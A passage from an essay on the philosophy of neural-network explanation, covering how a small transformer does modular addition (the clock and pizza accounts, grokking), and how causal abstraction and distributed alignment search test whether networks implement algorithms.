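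Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built circuit as what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed. By itself, the rebuilt circuit shows only that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, and a network could in principle detect them in another way. The traced connections show that InceptionV1 has the parts the algorithm needs, in the right places. Together, the circuit and the connections make a better case than a general appeal to miracles, because they bear on this particular explanation and give a specific reason to think that a wrong one would have been found out. But they cover only one ability in the early layers of one image classifier.

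Kästner and Crook consider two doubts about whether the approach can go much further. The first is that a model with 175 billion weights is too big. They reply that researchers look for patterns, which may involve many weights and recur throughout a network. Many of the curve detectors, for instance, are rotated versions of one another. Kästner and Crook accept that the work is slow and expensive and may be worth doing only where failures would be serious, but they expect some findings to carry over from one model to the next. The second doubt is that networks may not divide into parts with separate functions. They reply that the parts need not be neurons or layers, and that some systems are more divisible than others. They think researchers can learn how far a given network divides only by trying to divide it.

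## Explaining a network that learned to add

Researchers have made the most progress in dividing a network into working parts when the network is tiny. The best-known example is a network that does one kind of arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that they had fully reverse-engineered it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the network as a case study.

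The network does modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, where the modulus is 12, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. It takes in two numbers and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and picks the one with the highest score. The numbers arrive as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. The network first replaces each symbol with an embedding, a list of 128 numbers learned in training. An attention layer mixes the two embeddings, a layer of 512 neurons processes the mixture, and a last set of weights converts the neurons' activations into scores. The network was trained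 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right. It had never seen those pairs, so it must have learned some rule.

### Addition as rotation

The rule is easiest to see with a modulus of 7. If the numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly around a circle, they are about 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, which is a full turn plus 51.4°. A full turn returns to the same point, so the sum lands on 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

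According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works with coordinates instead of angles. With w = 2π/7, the steps are:

1. The embedding turns each number a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa). So 3 becomes (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97).
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine the pairs using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is (0.62, 0.78), the coordinates of 1.
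3. The last set of weights compares this point with the position of every candidate c, by computing cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This equals cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer.
4. The network does the same on several circles at once and adds up the scores. On a circle of frequency k, each number is k steps on from the one before, so w becomes 2πk/7.

For 3 + 5, the scores on the first two circles are:

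| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1: cos(2π(8 − c)/7) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2: cos(4π(8 − c)/7) | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One circle is enough to pick out 1 as the answer, but a second raises that answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60, because each circle has different runners-up. The larger lead matters more with a modulus of 113, where neighbours on a single circle are only 3.2° apart and the top two scores are 1 and 0.998. The trained network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

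### How good the evidence is

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that almost everything inside the network was periodic. When they broke the embeddings down into waves, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible amplitude, and the later layers relied on five of those. They then compared each step with the weights. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the last set of weights with an error below 0.55%. The neurons' activations along those directions matched the cosines and sines of w(a + b), which accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of the five cosines in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, which number about 1.4 million.

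They also tested the network by changing parts of it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, whereas removing everything else reduced its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70%. Blocking the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the values from the formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

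This is far better evidence than most claims about networks have. Some of the replacements improved the network, which Nanda and colleagues take as support for their account because it suggests that the account leaves out only noise. But it also means that their account describes a network that performs slightly better than the one they trained. A bigger gap is at step 2, where the formulas describe the neurons' outputs but not how the neurons produce them. Neurons only take weighted sums and set negative totals to zero, so it is not obvious how a layer of them multiplies one cosine by another.

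### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and asked whether other networks would learn it. They trained some networks with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which mixes the two embeddings in the same proportions whatever the inputs are. All the networks added modulo 59. Both kinds placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the networks with constant attention seemed to do step 2 differently. Zhong and colleagues called this second algorithm the pizza.

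A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 3 and 5 with a modulus of 7, the average lies inside the circle at 205.7°, halfway between the two. Doubling that angle gives 411.4°, which is again the position of 1. The network in effect finds which slice of the disc the average falls in. The score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by the average's distance from the centre. That distance is small when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With a modulus of 7, the right answer to 3 + 5 scores 0.62, but the right answer to 1 + 4 scores only 0.22. A clock would give both a score of 1.

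Because of this, Zhong and colleagues could tell the two apart. When they left a constant-attention network with only one of its circles, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with that one circle and 91.4% with three, since pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. They also compared networks with progressively stronger attention and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched at stronger attention, and some networks may combine the two.

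All of these networks give the same answers, so checking their answers cannot show which algorithm a network uses. An account that described the wrong algorithm would be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

Networks that learn modular addition don't always arrange the numbers in a circle either. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circles, and among deeper ones the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left it to later work to explain how those networks add.

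### One algorithm or two

Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are really the same. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start from the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Only 10 fits both, so the two remainders are enough to identify the number. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but McCracken and colleagues show that a neuron can provide similar information approximately. It is active only when the answer falls among numbers that are close together on that neuron's circle. Each circle narrows down the answer differently, and together they identify it. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks of one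 to four layers.

They compare their result to two programmers implementing the same standard search procedure with different data structures. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. Marr's algorithmic level therefore contains more than one level of description. "Multiply the coordinates" and "combine several approximate clues" both describe an algorithm, and networks that differ on the first can share the second.

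Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a stronger claim, that the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it "does not occur naturally in practice". They examined each neuron's total input before negative values are set to zero. In a true clock, these totals should depend only on a + b and trace out a circle. In both the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had published, the totals filled a disc, as expected for a pizza, and two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance. They then trained hundreds more networks and found that those with ordinary attention and those with constant attention were nearly alike. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without mixing them first, instead arranged the pairs (a, b) on a doughnut-shaped surface, of which the disc is a flattened version.

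If this is right, the attention layer mostly adds, and the neurons do the multiplying in both kinds of network. Much of what Nanda and colleagues reported about the embeddings and the scores could still be correct. But two years later, researchers were still revising the middle step of the field's standard example of a finished explanation.

### Neurons as thin rectangles

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons might do the multiplying. They point out that earlier researchers had treated this layer as a black box. Zhong and colleagues, for instance, had run every possible input through the layer to confirm that it doubles the angle, but this doesn't explain how it does so.

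Yip and colleagues studied networks with constant attention and a modulus of 59. They found that nearly every neuron works mainly on one frequency and has its own phase φ, a shift that determines which sums activate it most. The neuron's outgoing weights also follow a wave, and the phase of that wave is almost exactly 2φ. Within each frequency, the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions therefore resembles estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with one rectangle for each neuron. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the curve has a known area, where k now stands for the angular frequency and ReLU for the cut-off at zero:

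∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score from step 3, so the sum over all the neurons gives the product of two cosines, and no individual neuron has to multiply them.

In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%. They also wanted an error bound they could prove from the weights without running every input, because they measure understanding of a layer by how little computation such a proof takes. They could prove only that the error was no more than 48% to 70%. That is enough to show that the account has real content, but the gap between 5% and 70% shows that they do not fully understand why the errors are so small. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output.

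They also explained why the full scores of their supposed pizza network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variance against 86%. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have classified the network as a clock. The clock formula fits better because most neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave contributes most where the pizza is weakest, for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, and so makes the scores more even.

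*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of two-layer networks and proves part of it. It describes the neurons as voting. Each neuron gives a noisy signal, but their phases are balanced, so the noise cancels and the correct answer remains.

### Why the algorithm came so late

Even a complete account of how a finished network adds would not explain why training produced it or show whether another network would have turned out the same. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* sorts explanations along four axes: level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation. It applies them to grokking, the odd way the adding network learned. Grokking concerns that network's history, whereas the question of how the network adds concerns only its finished state.

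The network got its training pairs right early on but did badly on all the others. Little seemed to change for thousands of passes through the data. Then, after about 10,000, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final network used, they could look for them earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about 9,400, the circuit for adding on circles grew steadily, although accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved. The sudden improvement came after that, as the memorised answers faded.

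But why should a network that already gets its training pairs right keep changing? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training minimises

error on the training pairs + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Suppose that two circuits both give the right answer a score of 10, but one needs weights of total size 5 and the other 8. Training can then lower the total by strengthening the first and weakening the second, even if the network makes no mistakes. Grokking occurs, on this account, when the circuit that generalises is more efficient than the one that memorises but slower to learn. In a simple simulation they got grokking with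 both conditions in place, and it disappeared when they removed either one.

The account has testable consequences. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra pair it stores, while a circuit that adds does not. There should therefore be a critical training-set size below which memorising is more efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned to add would lose that ability if training continued on a small enough subset of the same pairs. They observed this effect, which they call ungrokking, and found that it set in sharply around a threshold that did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. They also thought that a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits near the critical size. This was harder to produce, but at least 6 of 200 networks ended up that way, and one example reached 83% accuracy.

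These results are impressive because nobody had reported either effect before, and the prediction about ungrokking could easily have failed. They also count against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's complaint that efficiency is not a real feature of the network, because changing the size of the training set changes the outcome as the theory predicts. Woodward holds that an explanation should provide this kind of information about how changes affect the outcome.

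Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete. Other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay, and they can only suggest that something else in training has a similar effect. They also do not know why the circuit that generalises is slower to develop. Their theory does not involve circles, and any efficient method of adding would fit it equally well.

### Would any network do the same?

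He and colleagues explain where the circles come from. They prove that, in a simplified version of training, the frequencies inside each neuron compete. A neuron starts with random weights, which contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grows fastest and crowds out the others. They compare this to a lottery. This suggests why Nanda and colleagues' network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Those frequencies probably had favourable starting weights, and another random start would have produced a different set.

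Researchers have also asked what would be true of any network trained on this task. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) starts from the margin, the amount by which the right answer beats its nearest rival. Training tends to increase the margin, and the paper shows that maximising it leads to waves of the kind researchers had found. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network's frequencies are random, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula gives four frequencies at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead by more than a tenth of its own score, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five.

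The conclusion depends on the premises, though. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* describes a network that does modular addition without relying on a few waves, so the task doesn't require them. The theorem also assumes an unusual penalty on the weights, as He and colleagues note, and many of Zhong and colleagues' networks didn't form neat circles. General laws about networks can also fail here. *Beyond Neural Collapse* points out that if the network followed a well-known tendency of trained classifiers, it would spread its 113 answers over 112 dimensions, but each circle takes up only two.

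Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about finding such laws. They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, simple formulas that predict how performance improves with size, and patterns that recur across very different networks. The theory would predict averages and broad quantities rather than the behaviour of particular neurons. Simon and colleagues also expect it to break down for many small or special networks, and the adding network may be one of them. If so, a mature theory of deep learning might reveal little about the network that researchers have explained best.

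### Causes or mathematics

The theorems about margins are a different kind of explanation from the experiments on frequencies. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that all explanations of machine-learning models are, strictly speaking, mathematical rather than causal. A trained model approximates a mathematical function. It is also software, which is an abstract specification that can run on many machines. There are causes at work in the computer running the adding network, such as charges moving through a chip. But when we ask why the network answers 1, we are usually asking about the function, not about a particular chip. If a faulty chip made the computer display 4, we would say that the computer had gone wrong, not that the network adds differently.

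Buijsman argues against researchers such as Erasmus and colleagues, who describe the signals passing between a network's units as causal interactions. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Buijsman keeps nearly all of Woodward's method. Buijsman takes the word "cause" out of Woodward's four conditions for an intervention and finds that a change to a model's input, training data or internal parts can still meet them all. On this view, when Nanda and colleagues removed a frequency, they were finding out how the output depends mathematically, rather than causally, on that frequency.

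Dropping causes is a problem because mathematical dependence often runs in both directions. Modular addition is an extreme case. Modulo 7, we can work out the answer 1 from the inputs 3 and 5, but we can just as easily work out the input 5 from the answer and the other input. We still want to say that the inputs explain the answer and not the reverse, as with the flagpole and its shadow. Buijsman finds the same symmetry in tools that start from a desired output and calculate the smallest change to the input that would produce it.

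Buijsman's solution relies on the order in which programs run. Any computer running the network must have the inputs before it can calculate the answer, and overwriting the answer at the end does not change the inputs.

An interventionist can reply that this reintroduces causation. The order of the steps matters because earlier steps in a running computer affect later ones, and Buijsman accepts that the direction of explanation may rest on causation in the machines that run the model. Researchers also learn what the function does by changing something in a real computer and observing the result. So it seems reasonable to keep calling the experiments on frequencies causal, as long as "the network" means something running on a computer. Training is even easier to see as causal, because it happens once, over hours, and the choice of training pairs affects the resulting weights.

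Buijsman's view fits the theorems best. His example is a proof that, except in special cases, no system can meet three common definitions of fairness at once. The proof explains why engineers keep having to trade one definition off against another, regardless of how any particular system works. The results about margins are similar. They contain no steps that run in sequence, so the order of execution cannot explain why the margin accounts for the waves rather than the reverse. Buijsman concludes that different explanations of models probably get their direction from different sources.

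## Explaining a network that compares pairs

Researchers could disagree about whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two partly because they had no agreed definition of when a network carries out an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes a definition and applies it to a puzzle from psychology. The solver sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if both pairs match or neither does. For example, the answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because neither of those pairs matches. The answer is no for two diamonds and two different faces, because only the diamonds match.

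Psychologists use versions of this puzzle, the hierarchical equality task, to test for abstract thought because it concerns a relation between relations. Two-year-old children and chimpanzees can do it if given symbols, while pigeons and other primates have not managed it. Some researchers concluded that the task requires explicit symbols and doubted that a neural network could learn it in a way that carried over to new objects. Neural networks can learn it in this way, so the question is how they do it.

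There is an obvious algorithm. With A₁ to A₄ standing for the four objects, it goes:

1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are the same, and 0 otherwise.
2. B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ are the same, and 0 otherwise.
3. The answer C is 1 (yes) if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and 0 (no) otherwise.

As with the clock and the pizza, correct answers alone can't show whether a network uses it.

### Matching interventions

The definition treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. The algorithm has seven variables (the four objects, B₁, B₂ and C), and the network has one for each unit. To run a model, one fixes the inputs and applies the rules in order. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. For instance, if neither pair matches, B₁ and B₂ are both 0 and the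 answer is yes. Setting B₁ to 1 changes the answer to no, although the objects are the same.

To compare a network L with an algorithm H, one needs a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Here Run(Lᵢ) is the state that the network ends up in after intervention i. One can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and both routes have to lead to the same state. The two models then agree about what happens and also about what would happen if someone changed something.

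A constructive abstraction links each of the algorithm's variables to a particular part of the network, which an exact transformation need not do. It gives each variable its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, and a function that computes the variable's value from the group's activations. Some units may belong to no group. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every such abstraction can be built from three operations: leaving variables out, combining several variables into one, and treating different values of a variable as the same. An example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo shows why it can help to ignore differences between values. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

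### A network built by hand

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* includes a small network with hand-picked weights that the algorithm abstracts exactly. Each object is a 0 or a 1, and the first layer has four units:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄)
H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first pair matches, H₁ and H₂ are both 0; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. Their sum, p, is therefore 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Likewise, q, the sum of H₃ and H₄, is 0 if the second pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The next layer's four units compute max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds the results and replaces a negative total with 0. An output of 0 means yes.

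| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Total | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | Yes |
| Match | Mismatch | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| Mismatch | Match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |

The minus signs are essential. The last two weights appear as 0.99 in some copies of the paper, but two mismatched pairs would then give 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no".

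In this network, H₁ and H₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 when H₁ and H₂ are equal. H₃ and H₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way, and the output corresponds to C. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the algorithm. H₁ and H₂ also encode which of two mismatched objects was the 1, but this makes no difference to the answer, just as the shade of red makes no difference to the bird.

Researchers usually test a correspondence like this with interchange interventions. They run the network on a base input and on a source input, copy some activations from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. For example, in the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, only the first pair matches, so the network's answer is no. In the source input 0, 1, 0, 0, the first pair does not match. Copying H₁ and H₂ from the source run makes p equal to 1, lowers the output from 0.01 to 0, and changes the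 answer to yes. Copying B₁ in the algorithm also changes the answer to yes, because B₁ and B₂ are then both 0.

The correspondence fails outside the states that inputs can produce. Suppose someone sets H₁ and H₂ both to 1 while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, which ought to count as a match, but the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so the network's answer is no. No input puts H₁ and H₂ in that state, and the definition allows us to leave the translation undefined there. On this view, an explanation has to be right only about interventions that put each part of the network into a state that some input would produce.

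### Rotating the activations

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Training tends to spread one piece of information over many units and to involve each unit in several pieces. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can hide an algorithm, using a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its two units rotate the inputs by 20°:

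h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This is right for all four possible inputs, because the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise.

Suppose we guess that h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. If so, copying h₁ from a run on 1, 1 into a run on 0, 1 should make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. On 0, 1, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value on 1, 1, brings h₁ + h₂ to only 1.54, and the output is still no. If we first rotate the activations back by 20°, the new coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Copying x₁ from the other run and then undoing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the output changes to yes, as it should. The network represents the two inputs separately, but each is spread across both units.

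A translation is any reversible change of coordinates. An algorithm is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some permitted translation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes this as the definition of implementing an algorithm. Which algorithms a network implements then depends on which translations are permitted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if all translations are permitted, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for solving it.

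Even a simple translation can have odd results. Imagine a circuit in which D₁ records whether the first pair matches and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, which is enough to translate the circuit into the three-step algorithm. Setting B₁ to 1 then means fixing D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ so that it depends only on the last two objects. Many people would say that this circuit uses a different method. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* attributes that reaction to our standards for good explanations and tentatively keeps the broad definition of implementation.

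### Learning the rotation

Nobody could guess the right rotation for a layer of 16 units, so Geiger and colleagues developed a way to learn it, called distributed alignment search. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the rotation changes. The procedure repeats these steps many times:

1. Run the network on a base input and one or two source inputs, up to the chosen layer.
2. Multiply each run's activations by the rotation matrix R to get new coordinates.
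3. Replace the base run's coordinates for B₁, say the first eight, with those from a source run. Another source can supply the coordinates for B₂.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R to get ordinary activations again, and run the rest of the network.
5. Make the same replacements in the algorithm, and adjust R slightly to bring the network's answer closer to the algorithm's.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. On this task, guessing would score about 0.5.

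Geiger and colleagues tried this on three-layer networks that had learned hierarchical equality perfectly. The objects were lists of random numbers, and the networks also got the answer right for lists they had not met in training. For comparison, the researchers assigned the variables directly to windows of units, and to the individual units that came closest to the learned rotation. They also tested other algorithms that would solve the task. The accuracies in the first layer were as follows, with ranges covering different sizes of layer and different numbers of coordinates:

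| Intermediate variables | Learned rotation | Best window of units | Closest units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Only whether the first pair matches | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Only the first object's identity | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The perfect score came from a layer of 16 units with eight coordinates for each variable. With one coordinate each, the score was 0.88. In the second layer, accuracy for the three-step algorithm fell to between 0.51 and 0.67, presumably because the network was already combining the two results. No direct grouping of units worked, but the researchers searched only windows of units, not every possible group. They reported the best of three attempts, measured on the same data they used to learn the rotation, so the figures may be slightly too high.

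These results are strong evidence against an algorithm that carries the first object forward and does all the comparing at the end. They are compatible with the algorithm that checks only the first pair as a separate step, but that is hardly a competing explanation, since it is the three-step algorithm without B₂.

### What a perfect score can hide

A perfect score is also possible if the network has only stored both objects and left the comparison for a later layer, because copying two objects also copies whether they match. Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for a further rotation that would isolate the first object's identity within the coordinates for B₁. They got accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing. They concluded that the network had already compared the objects and was not just storing them.

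They got the opposite result with BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "a man is talking to someone in a car". The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the direction of the inference. In BERT's ninth layer, a rotation matched both variables perfectly. But the coordinates for the relation between the words could be split into a part for each word, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.98. At that point BERT was apparently representing the two words themselves rather than the relation between them.

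Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights, which answered at chance. When these networks were small, no rotation raised accuracy. When a layer had vastly more units than the 16 numbers in the input, the search found rotations that did, even though the network could not do the task. This is a reason for caution when applying the method to large models, as researchers soon did. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), for instance, applied it to the language model Alpaca, using a version that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

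*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the test can go wrong in a trained model. A language model might correctly choose between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. If we add a unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, but connect it to nothing later in the model, the model behaves exactly as before. But an alignment map can combine this unit with the direction in the activations that controls the verb. Copying the combined quantity from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are". The model therefore passes the test for an algorithm that uses plural verbs for women, although it follows no such rule.

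Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create a parasite feature if one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Rotations can also create one, under stricter conditions.

Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Using a map slightly more flexible than a rotation, they seemed to find a variable for carrying the one. A successful intervention on this variable changes the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But when they deleted the two dimensions they had found, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. The model can probably carry without those dimensions, but the evidence isn't conclusive because language models sometimes compensate for missing parts. The networks that compare pairs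 are less open to this doubt, because their layers had only 16 or 32 units and Geiger and colleagues used nothing more flexible than a rotation.

### What this adds to Woodward

Causal abstraction makes precise Woodward's idea that a few coarse quantities can make many fine ones irrelevant, and provides a test for when they do. In the hand-built network, swapping the values of H₁ and H₂ never changes the answer, so anyone who knows B₁ doesn't need to know H₁ and H₂ as well.

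Franklin-Hall's problem remains, because cutting a forty-layer network into four blocks also produces a constructive abstraction, in which each variable consists of all the activations in a block. The three-step algorithm is better because it is short, uses ideas people already have, and would work for any kind of object, but the definition of implementation requires none of these properties.

The algorithm also helps us say what the network's internal states represent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* takes the meanings of the inputs and outputs as given, and uses the causal roles of the states in between to assign them content. If x₃ and x₄ stand for two faces, then H₃ and H₄ together represent whether the faces have the same expression and meet Harding's three criteria. In a trained network, the content may belong to a region in the space of possible activations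 rather than to any group of units.

However, a state's causal role may not settle what the state represents. In BERT's ninth layer, the coordinates that held two words had exactly the effects we would expect if they held a judgement about whether one word implies the other. It is also hard to know how far a role extends. Suppose a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child has a general idea of sameness, they should be able to solve the puzzle with pairs of arrows too. If they can't, the state we took to represent sameness represented at most sameness among a narrower range of things.

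### A mistake or a different algorithm

An exact abstraction either holds or fails. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this makes partial explanations hard to reason about, so researchers use approximate versions. They must choose how to measure how similar two results are, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarise the scores. Interchange intervention accuracy counts only identical answers as similar and averages the scores. Someone concerned with safety might prefer the worst-case score, or require a perfect match on dangerous inputs and accept a weaker match on others.

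Suppose a network almost always agrees with the three-step algorithm, but treats one pair of different faces as a match. We could call this a mistake, or we could write a new algorithm that differs from the old one only in setting B₂ to 1 for that pair. The new algorithm matches the network perfectly, so by the strict definition it is the one the network implements. On this description, the network has correctly followed a strange rule. If we always wrote exceptions into the algorithm like this, we could never say that a network's internal state misrepresented anything. Many philosophers think a state that can't misrepresent anything doesn't represent anything either.

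*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives reasons why the less accurate algorithm may still explain more. The network may belong to a larger system that treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. A simpler algorithm may also give better predictions. Counting bits doesn't help much with a single exception, because writing it into the algorithm takes about as much space as listing it as a correction. Testing similar faces would be more useful. If the network also treats many of those as matches, it probably follows a looser rule about resemblance, and neither algorithm describes it well.

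An imperfect score can also mean that a network does different things with different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and tried to find out which two it added first. Up to layer 4 it kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had the total. In between, the hypothesis that it had added the first two numbers fitted more of the interventions than the hypotheses for the other pairs, but still only some of them. The hypothesis that a layer already held the total scored perfectly at every layer, even the early ones, because copying enough of the activations copies all three numbers.

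Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the middle layers hold different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combined the hypotheses into one algorithm that takes different steps depending on the input. For inputs that no hypothesis fits, the algorithm has no intermediate steps. Putting more inputs into that group can always raise the accuracy, but it leaves those inputs unexplained. So they measured both accuracy and the number of inputs that the hypotheses explained, and found that at any given accuracy the combined algorithm explained more inputs than a single hypothesis did.

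## The proof that any network can be matched to any algorithm

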